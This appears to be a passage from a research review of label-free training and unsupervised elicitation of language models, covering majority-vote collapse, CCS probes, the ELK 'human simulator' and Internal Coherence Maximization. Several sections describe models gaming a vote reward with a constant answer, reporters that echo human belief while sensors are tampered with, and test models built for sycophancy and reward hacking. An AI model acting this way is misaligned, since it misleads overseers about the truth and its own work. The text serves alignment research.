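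The reward and the KL divergence between the model's outputs and those of the original model both jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few unrelated words or symbols followed by the number 1 in a box. For example, one problem asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, and the correct answer is 8. The trained model wrote "espionage" followed by 1, whereas the original model had begun a sensible derivation.

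Shafayat and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that giving the same response to every problem is an optimal policy under this reward, and may be easier to learn than mathematics. The rule "answer 1" produces agreement even on problems the model has never seen. The reward does not favour 1 over any other number. The model may have settled on 1 because small whole numbers are common answers in mathematics, but the researchers did not test this.

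The model seems to collapse sooner on harder problems. At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy began to fall before the model had seen every problem once. On MATH, the model collapsed only after more than two passes. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without extra training in mathematics, was also stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO, and its results on AIME were mixed. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that when problems are hard, a model can raise its reward more easily by abandoning what it knows than by learning to solve them.

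The model did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, without the answers, before testing it on them. This approach is called *test-time reinforcement learning*. The model settled on a single answer for nearly every question, but the answers differed between questions, and its accuracy stayed high. The researchers conjecture that with so few questions, the samples soon agree on each one and the updates stop, whereas a large collection keeps producing new disagreements, which the model can remove all at once by applying one rule to every question. The gain over a majority vote by the model before this training was small.

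### Right reasoning, then the answer 0

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that a model could still reason correctly after its answers collapsed. They trained several models by rewarding answers that agreed with the vote of 16 samples. Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water to get a given concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 g, then gave 0 as its final answer. When another question asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed, the model derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all 16 samples ended with 0.

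The vote compares only final answers, so it does not directly constrain the reasoning. A trainer could catch this failure by also requiring the final answer to follow from the reasoning before it. That would rule out the 0 in both examples, but a model that makes the same mistake in its reasoning every time would still pass.

Of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained this way, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting, on both mathematics and science. It had been trained on about a trillion extra tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text before the experiment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics even as its training reward rose. Rewarding a model instead for its confidence in the words it writes led to collapse in every setting they tried.

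Rahman and colleagues argue that success depends on whether the model's reasoning already supports its final answers before this training, a property they call reasoning faithfulness. To test this, they took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning and correct final answers. This version improved under majority voting and did better on the held-out tests than any other version they tried. When they left the reasoning out of the fine-tuning problems, voting did not work even with the extra mathematical text. Starting bias therefore had a large effect here, and they had improved it with correct answers before the label-free training began.

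### When the wrong answers differ from question to question

A trainer who knows none of the correct answers can still detect a model that answers 0 to everything, by counting how many different answers it gives. This check fails when a model settles on a different wrong answer to each question. In the example of 16 samples, training may end with every sample giving the common wrong answer and reasoning that leads to it. The model's answer to the next question is different and may be right. The wrong answers in such a mixture are coherent fabrication.

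Wrong majorities like this are common on hard problems. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) took 64 samples from Qwen3-4B-Base on each of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After they trained the model on votes for 20 steps, using other problems, the most common answer was still wrong on 53 of the 66.

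The repairs are surprising, though, since a vote on one question can only return the answer the model already gives most often. Wilson and colleagues found that the 13 repairs were about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. They also cite Zuo and colleagues, who introduced test-time reinforcement learning with majority votes. In that work, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even a single sample was right more often than the original model's majority vote. Training on some questions must therefore have improved the answers to others.

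### Scattered errors cancel

A model uses the same parameters for every question, and each training step sums the updates from a whole batch of questions. Wilson and colleagues found that, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, less than 1% of the resulting change in a model's output on a question came from that question's own reward. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of 256 questions, but they estimated that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those.

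To see when this works, they compared the update from the vote, G_vote, with the update that true answers would have produced on the same samples, G_true:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_true + E

E is the part of the vote's update at right angles to G_true. β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the true update missing from the vote's update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, since the model moves in the right direction but less far. The size of E relative to G_true is the *misdirection*, which turns the update away from the true one.

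Random errors in the reward mostly shrink the expected update. Suppose each reward flips, from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1, with probability ε. A sample whose true reward is r then has an expected reward of (1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε and leaves the true reward's difference from its average, multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction but is 40% as long as it would be without errors.

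Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They measured the cosine between updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, and corrected it for the noise from using a limited number of questions. They also flipped rewards by the same rule on every question, withholding the reward from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones.

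| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |

Values slightly above 1 are estimation error, and the estimate for 30.8% was too noisy for a confidence interval. With about 20% of the rewards wrong, random flips left the update's direction unchanged, while flips by length turned it most of the way to a right angle from the true update. With 30.8% wrong, flips by length turned it slightly past a right angle.

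The number of questions in a batch, B, explains the difference. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as the square root of B. The true updates share a direction, perhaps because careful reasoning helps on many problems, and their sum grows in proportion to B once the batch is large. If the errors share a direction too, they grow just as fast. Wilson and colleagues proved an exact formula for this. Let a fraction ε of the questions have a wrong majority, let ρ_true and ρ_error be the average alignment between different questions' true updates and between their errors, and suppose that one question's error is as large as its true update. Then:

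misdirection² = ε · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_error] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_true]

Take ε = 0.3 and ρ_true = 0.02, which is close to the alignment they measured on questions with a right majority.

| Questions per batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors (ρ_error = 0) | Misdirection, errors as aligned as the true updates (ρ_error = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

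Bigger batches remove the misdirection from unrelated errors, but with aligned errors it never falls below 0.30.

The errors from majority voting were almost unrelated. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, their average alignment was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about as low as for random rewards and at least 28 times lower than for the true updates. Across five models from two families, the direction of the vote's expected update was statistically indistinguishable from the true direction.

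Rahman and colleagues ran a related test over much longer training. They replaced the true answers to some training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers, which are what a wrong majority would have supplied. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did about as well as with clean answers. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science. Llama models, and Qwen on puzzles about graphs, got worse once 50% were replaced. These wrong answers were fixed in advance, so they could not change as the model came to agree more with itself. Under majority voting the answers can change in this way, and it also led to collapse in several of the same models.

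### Where the cancellation stops

The result that errors cancel concerns single steps. Wilson and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, one on votes and one on true answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% for the copy trained on votes and to 84.5% for the copy trained on true answers. The gains in single-sample accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 and 26.2 points. Training on votes therefore mainly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently, while training on true answers also changed what that answer was.

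They could not fully explain the gap. Small errors that persist from step to step may contribute to it. Over nine consecutive steps, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.4 for the true updates. The summed errors grew slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Nine steps is a short period, and a small error shared across steps matters more the longer a model trains.

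Wilson and colleagues' experiments also ended well before the stage where Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse. The outputs of the copy trained on votes became much more random after step 15, and the team did not analyse training beyond step 20. They ran full training on only one model. They note that Qwen models can improve even from rewards unrelated to correctness, so part of the gain may have little to do with whether the votes were right.

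The two studies are compatible if the collapse comes from errors that share a direction. An update towards "answer 1" on one question also makes the model more likely to answer 1 on others. Once that answer starts to win votes on many questions, the errors add up and will not cancel at any batch size. Batch size may also have mattered, since Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared direction of the true updates begins to dominate at around 40 to 50 questions, and Shafayat and colleagues used 16. But errors can cancel over several small steps, so the small batch is at best part of the explanation.

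By the same reasoning, majority voting should do badly where many questions lead to the same mistake. Wilson and colleagues give the example of widely shared misconceptions. Mathematics may be unusually well suited to majority voting, because mistakes in one calculation rarely resemble mistakes in another.

### How a question locks in

Most questions still end up with a single answer, and Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied which one in *The Race Is Decided Early!* They used multiple-choice questions with ten options, so that a model's answer is one letter and its exact probabilities are easy to compute. For each of three models, they took 500 questions and trained on one at a time until some letter reached a probability of 95%, when they call the question *locked in*. In separate runs with several questions at once, they kept training for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 locked-in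 questions ever changed its answer.

Each update changes an answer's raw score by its share of the samples times 1 − f if it won the vote, or times −f if it lost, where f is the winner's share. In the example of 16 samples, f is 7/16. The common wrong answer gains 7/16 × 9/16, or about 0.25. The right answer loses 6/16 × 7/16, or about 0.16, and each of the others loses about 0.03. If the right answer wins the vote in the next 16 samples, its score rises and the wrong answer's score falls. But the first answer to build up a clear lead wins most of the later votes, and each win widens the lead. In one simulated example with groups of 8 samples, the answer that started second finished first in 30% of runs. In 90% of runs, the last lead change came long before the question typically locked in.

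Hwang and colleagues proved a formula for this race for the simple case in which each answer has its own separate score and the steps are small:

P(the runner-up wins) = P(Y > gap / (σ√η))

Y is a standard normal random variable, the gap is the difference between the two leading raw scores at the start, η is the step size, and σ measures the noise in the votes. A 30% chance corresponds to a ratio of about 0.52 on the right-hand side. Steps a quarter of the size double the ratio and lower the chance to about 15%, while steps four times as large halve the ratio and raise the chance to about 40%. The model almost always keeps its starting answer when the steps are small, and luck matters more when they are large. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. Large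 steps would correct some of those, but they would also overturn right answers that started with a small lead.

In real models, the simple formula fit the outcomes only when Hwang and colleagues treated the steps as 12 to 40 times larger than they were. The answers share parameters, so lowering a losing letter's score also changes the scores of the two leading letters, often by different amounts, which can determine which one wins. Before training, they therefore measured how much changing each letter's score changes every other letter's score, then simulated each run 2,000 times with those measurements fixed. Their forecasts of whether the leading answer would win beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes by 0.057 to 0.084 in Brier score. The forecasts ranked questions well, but the probabilities were too extreme for some models and too cautious for others.

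These results support steps 3 and 4 of the argument for coherent fabrication. Starting bias, sampling luck and the links between answers inside the network were enough to predict which answer the model would settle on for a question, without any information about which answer was true.

When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions at once, the answer that started in the lead won on only 68% of them, whereas it would have won on 83% if the model had trained on each question separately. Questions that settled on an answer early kept pushing the others towards their winning letters. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, influence between questions helped by correcting some wrong majorities, but here it made the outcome depend on which letters won first. Single-letter answers probably make this worse, since "B" can be an answer to every question and a push towards it can affect them all.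 Hwang and colleagues tested only small models that answered without reasoning, and they leave open what happens with long reasoning and free-form answers.

### Guards against collapse and wrong majorities

Some of the proposed remedies need a few correct answers, and others try to do without them.

| Guard | Needs correct answers? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training when accuracy peaks on 1% of DAPO (Shafayat and colleagues) | Yes, for about 170 problems | Accuracy on the other tests stays close to its best |
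| Take the votes once, from the original model, and keep them fixed (Shafayat and colleagues) | No | Training is much more stable and reaches about the same accuracy |
| Train only on the third of DAPO where the original model's samples agree most (Shafayat and colleagues) | No | No collapse in three passes, and accuracy close to training on true answers |
| Train on mathematical text and worked reasoning first (Rahman and colleagues) | Yes, for the worked reasoning | Llama-3.2-3B improves under voting, where its standard chat version did not |
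| Double the batch from 256 to 512 questions (Wilson and colleagues) | No | Majority accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems is 54.5%, against 58.2% with true answers |

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. It uses the labelled problems only as a held-out check, and a small sample is enough to find the stopping point because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test. It prevents the collapse, but it keeps the wrong answers that the model has already settled on for some questions by the time accuracy peaks.

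When the votes are fixed before training, a model that drifts towards one answer can no longer add votes for it. Evidence is mixed on whether this makes training less effective. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes are nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, but that training on them produces far less of the true update. They therefore recommend voting with the current model on fresh and varied questions. Shafayat and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from fixing the votes. Fixed votes also keep every wrong majority from the original model, even if the model later improves.

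Training on problems where the samples already agree makes the vote more reliable and gives the model less incentive to collapse. In the experiment, the reward quickly reached about 0.9 out of 1, which left little to gain from applying one rule to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues think this is probably why the model did not collapse, but they add that it still might with longer training. Selecting by agreement also treats a question as easy when the model confidently repeats a misconception.

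Hwang and colleagues list newer methods meant to make wrong majorities less likely to win. Some check sampled answers with outside tools before the vote, some replace the reward when the consensus looks uncertain, and others train a separate verifier alongside the model. Outside tools can provide independent evidence, since the result of running a calculation doesn't depend on the model's answer. Methods that use only the model's own answers or confidence have no such evidence for telling a right consensus from a wrong one.

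They also propose using their forecasts to find questions whose outcome is still open and labeling those. This would help when the top answers are close, as in the case of 7 samples against 6. It would not help when 15 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer, because the method would forecast a win for that answer and not choose the question for labeling.

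## Finding what a model knows from the coherence of its answers

Majority voting can only favour answers that a model already gives. Other researchers have looked for knowledge inside a model that is missing from its answers. A model trained to imitate text will repeat common misconceptions, because people write them down, but it may still represent the truth internally, since the facts help to predict most text. If people could read this representation, they could learn answers that they can't work out themselves, but they must first find it without knowing any answers. The usual proposal is to look for a representation that is logically consistent, as true answers must be.

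### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS leaves the model unchanged and trains a *probe*, a small classifier, on the model's *activations*, which are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output.

1. Turn each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true and the other is false.
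2. Run the model on both and record the activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe might only detect which word came last.
4. Train the probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. The probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

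If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the constraint that the two probabilities sum to 1. On its own, it has a degenerate solution, which is to answer 0.5 for everything. The second term favors confidence, since it is zero only if one of the two probabilities is 0. With both terms, answering 0.5 to both texts gives a loss of 0.25, and the best constant answer, 0.4, gives a loss of 0.2. A probe that gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other has a loss of zero.

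Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question reverses every answer but leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues therefore scored both readings of the probe against the correct answers and reported the better one. They note that trainers could in principle use conjunctions to choose the right reading without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them is false, so their conjunction is also false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

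They tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. The averages below leave out one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 62.8% |
| Ask directly, then adjust so that half the answers are "yes" | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Linear probe trained on the correct answers | 83.7% |

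CCS also stayed accurate when the model's own answers got worse. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy on direct questions fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on the other models. The CCS result was surprising in 2022 because the method uses no labels.

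### Every set of answers can earn a perfect score

Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features inside a language model besides truth would be consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss itself does not support this. Suppose h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as "1 if the question has an even number of letters", and a probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − h = 0, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is also 0. Both terms of the loss are therefore zero, and the probe's answer to every question is h.

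Since h was arbitrary, n questions allow 2ⁿ sets of confident answers with a perfect score, only one of which is entirely right. For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions, which allow 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, such sets.

The result also covers imperfect probes. Suppose we replace each probability p that a probe gives with 1 − p, but only on some chosen group of questions. If p⁺ was 0.9 and p⁻ was 0.2 on one of those questions, they become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it measures only how close the lower probability is to 0. Farquhar and colleagues found no reason for this bias towards low probabilities, so they changed the term to measure the distance to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The corrected term is 0.01 both before and after the replacement. So for any probe that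 training finds, and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss.

These proofs allow the probe to be any function of the question, but a CCS probe is linear and so can't produce every set of answers. It answers "yes" when its weighted sum is higher for the "Yes" text than for the "No" text. Geometry limits how many ways such a rule can divide n questions. If each activation has d numbers, the maximum is

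2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten questions and only three numbers per activation, the probe could produce at most 92 of the 1,024 sets of answers. But the activations of large models contain thousands of numbers. When d is as large as n, the maximum is 2ⁿ, so the limit excludes nothing, and when there are twice as many questions as numbers, it still allows half of all sets. Step 3 does exclude two of them. After the subtraction, the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations add up to zero, so a linear probe can't answer "yes" to every question or "no" to every question.

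A linear probe is therefore a real restriction only when there are many questions, and even then it mostly rules out arbitrary sets of answers. It doesn't rule out features that the model represents simply, such as the topic of a text or the opinion of someone in it.

### What the probes found

Farquhar and colleagues used only linear probes, so their experiments show what this restriction achieves in practice. They tested three models and, for each setting, trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use negation.

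In one experiment, the model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with "Banana" added at random to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy. Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same added word, but the probe must give them opposite answers, so these probes had found a direction that combines the added word with the "positive" or "negative" before it. That combination is as consistent across negation as the truth is, though it is a strange feature for a model to represent so prominently.

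A more realistic version introduced Alice as an expert, then added her opinion of the review, again chosen at random, in a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately, but not whether the review was positive. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this on Chinchilla and on T5, an older model. On a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, it took several repetitions, so such training gives some protection.

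In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the question being asked. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she opposes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers on companies but did well on other topics. PCA was mostly right in this experiment.

The wording of ordinary prompts also affected the results. On questions about common misconceptions, the probes did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better when the prompt began with an instruction to read each question literally and avoid myths. Trainers who lack correct answers have no principled way to choose between such prompts.

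A linear probe trained on the correct answers worked well in these experiments, so the activations still contained the right information. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Emmons, who found that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Most of CCS's success therefore came from the contrast pairs and from how prominent the truth happened to be, and the consistency constraint added little.

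It is less clear that the probes found anything like Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that checked whether two words in the prompt matched would have given the same results.

### The human simulator

Alice is a small case of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a year before CCS. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would work by tampering with the cameras. The predictor's internal state might contain information about the tampering, even though the predicted video looks fine.

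The trainers therefore add a *reporter*, a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. They train it on situations simple enough for a person to judge correctly. Two different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly. A *direct translator* finds the information about the diamond in the predictor's state and reports it. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

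| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and plays an old recording to the cameras | No | Yes |

The trainers supplied correct answers here as well as constraints, but those answers don't distinguish the two reporters. The reporters differ only where human judgement is wrong, and people can't supply correct answers there.

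Adding logical constraints doesn't help either. In the third situation, the human simulator would also answer that nobody has opened the vault and that no alarm should have sounded. A sensible person's beliefs are consistent with each other, so a model of those beliefs passes the same logical checks as the truth. People checking the answers would also accept them, since they are the answers people expect. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to face this problem for the same reason, even if those methods use richer constraints than negation.

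Collin Burns, who introduced CCS with colleagues, has suggested that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many, because predicting text on the internet is easier for a model that represents the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Even if there were 1,000 coherent viewpoints, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could be enough to single one out, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But ruling out the human simulator takes at least one question that people would get wrong and whose right answer the trainers know. The trainers could create such questions by tampering with the cameras. A reporter that simulated a person who knew about these tests would still pass.

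### Is the truth the cheapest consistent answer?

Even if many sets of answers satisfy the constraints, one could still expect training to reach the true set because it takes the least work to produce. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a direct translator only has to look this up. A human simulator must also reconstruct what a person would see and think. Trainers could add a penalty for reporters that are complicated to describe or slow to run. If neither reporter makes mistakes in training, the penalty determines which one training favors.

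But the direct translator is not always simpler. It becomes more complex the more the predictor's way of representing the world differs from a person's. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between these two models of the world. If nothing in the predictor's state corresponds simply to "diamond", the translator has to assemble the idea from many pieces. Simulating a person does not become more complex in this way as the predictor becomes more capable. A predictor trained on human writing may even contain a usable model of what people believe, which would make the simulator simpler still.

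The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to proposed ways of penalising the human simulator. One proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state, since a human simulator might give the same bland answers in many situations. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which possible worlds fit what the cameras show, uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one, and answers every question as if that world were real. If the human simulator was already much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this version is too. Its answers are detailed, varied, and consistent with each other and with the video, but they can all be false.

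This counterexample shows that the truth is not guaranteed to be the easiest answer to produce, but not how often a human simulator would be easier in practice. The center was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if it could conceive of one failure.

In the probe experiments with ordinary prompts, the most prominent direction in the activations often separated right answers from wrong ones, which supports the reply. One sentence about Alice in the prompt was enough to change that. Comparing size or running time couldn't have identified the correct linear probe either, since all linear probes on the same activations have the same number of weights and take the same time to run.

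### Internal Coherence Maximization

A newer method relies openly on what the model already represents and uses logical constraints mainly to prevent degenerate solutions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, call it Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with unlabelled examples, such as mathematics problems with proposed solutions, and searches for the set of true-or-false labels D with the highest score:

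U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is *mutual predictability*. For each example, the model reads all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to this example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is high when each label is easy to guess from the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same problem are both labeled "true". α sets the relative weight of P(D) and I(D) and is usually between 20 and 50.

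Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The third says that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth says the reverse. There are 16 ways to label the statements true or false. A statement and its reverse can't both be true or both be false, which leaves four. A model that understands harmlessness associates honesty with correct code, so mutual predictability favours the two sets of labels that treat them alike. One set calls honesty and correct code more harmless, and the other calls lying and hacking more harmless. Only the model's own understanding of "harmless" favours the first.

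ICM can't check every set of labels for thousands of examples, so it builds the set step by step. It begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and repairs any contradiction by trying every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls during the search. For a change that lowers the score by 5, this probability is 61% at the first step and 2% at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from poor starting labels.

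Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels and tested them on new examples. The "supplied labels" in the table are the correct answers, except for helpfulness, where each label is one person's preference.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
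| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

Before fine-tuning, the models scored close to chance on the first three tasks, at 48%, 60% and 50%. The blog task shows most clearly that labels can be coherent without being accurate. Five people labelled pairs of posts without any contradictions, but they were right on only 53.8% of the training examples. ICM's labels followed the same consistency rule and led to about 80% accuracy. The rule therefore had little to do with the accuracy, which came from what the model had already learned.

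Wen and colleagues were sceptical of their own results, so they removed the correct answers from the data files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings separately. The models may still have seen some of the benchmark questions in their original training, but the team thinks this is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models did so badly before fine-tuning.

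Several further tests show what determined the labels:

- When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because the search corrected most of them.
- Without the logical rules, ICM did slightly worse on misconceptions. On helpfulness it almost always collapsed to the same label for every example.
- When the researchers replaced ICM's labels with ones that were equally accurate but had randomly placed errors, the models did worse.

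The last result means ICM's mistakes fit the model's own idea of the task. This made the labels better for training, but it also means the remaining errors follow a pattern and would be hard to find by looking for inconsistencies.

ICM fails when the model has no concept that matches what people want. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which one poem mentioned the sun, and declared that the sun poem was always better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Coherence could not have revealed the rule, because a model's ordinary taste in poetry is also a coherent way to label the pairs.

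Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's newest models. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses without human judgements, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it for reinforcement learning. A separate production-grade reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained on human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. Human labels still helped where the original model was weak. On two difficult sets of comparisons, most reward models were close to chance, but the one based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

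### When the truth is not the most prominent pattern

ICM's score measures how well the labels express one concept, which need not be truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied it to *personas*, the viewpoints of particular groups such as the people of one country. On GlobalOpinionQA, a survey dataset, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for correct labels. Labels that were just as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did worse. Accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. This is useful for representing many viewpoints, but it also supports the worry about simulated beliefs, because the same search will label mathematics solutions correctly or survey questions as a given group would, depending only on the prompt.

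*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the success of ICM and similar methods. Coherence favors some sets of answers over others, and the original model determines which ones. The paper argues that this preference is the best available, because the model has learned from more data than any alternative and so comes closest to the process that produced the data. For a language model, that process is largely people writing, so the guarantee is weakest where people commonly write falsehoods. The paper also calls the procedure semi-supervised, since the original training supplies information that the coherence step does not.

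*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the good results depend on convenient data. It compares CCS, PCA, probes trained on easy questions with known answers (such as which of two numbers is larger), and an approximation of ICM that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels as a guide. No method did well reliably on any of the three challenges.

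In the first, another pattern was more prominent than the truth. The researchers took pairs of mathematics solutions, one right and one wrong, and modified one solution in each pair, chosen at random. The methods lost more accuracy when the researchers added a character who agreed with that solution than when they changed its tense, a less prominent feature. A separate test used politicians' statements, with a prompt to judge either whether a statement was true or which political side it favoured. Most methods found the political side with either prompt.

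The second challenge was training data with mostly one kind of answer. Most computer commands that a security team sees are safe, so Canavan and colleagues tried training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. After step 3 of CCS, a linear probe can't give every question the same answer, so when all the correct answers are the same, the probe must divide the examples by something else.

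For the third, they mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. The confidence term in CCS penalises a probability of 0.5, so it discourages uncertainty about the political claims.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised predictors and adding easy labelled questions to the unsupervised training. Both sometimes helped, but neither solved the problems reliably. The easy questions can pick out the concept the trainers mean, but only if the model treats the hard questions as cases of the same concept.

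### Consistency across differently worded prompts

Trainers can also require a model's behaviour to be coherent, so that it responds in the same way however a user words a request. Africa and Mani found that this can strengthen sycophancy, but their finding depends on how they built their test models. They fine-tuned copies of seven open models, giving each copy one of four faults. For every fault, they made five copies of each of the five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and one copy of each of the two larger models, for a total of 108.

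- *Sycophancy*: the models trained on questions about greatest common divisors in which a user suggested the right answer and the model agreed. The tests used wrong suggestions, such as 8 for the numbers 48 and 18, where the answer is 6.
- *Reward hacking*: the models trained on low-stakes examples of cheating, such as writing a program that only works on the test cases, or choosing a lenient grader.
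- *Emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training: the models trained on material such as risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation*: the models trained on restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with certain ratings, and the tests reversed the pattern.

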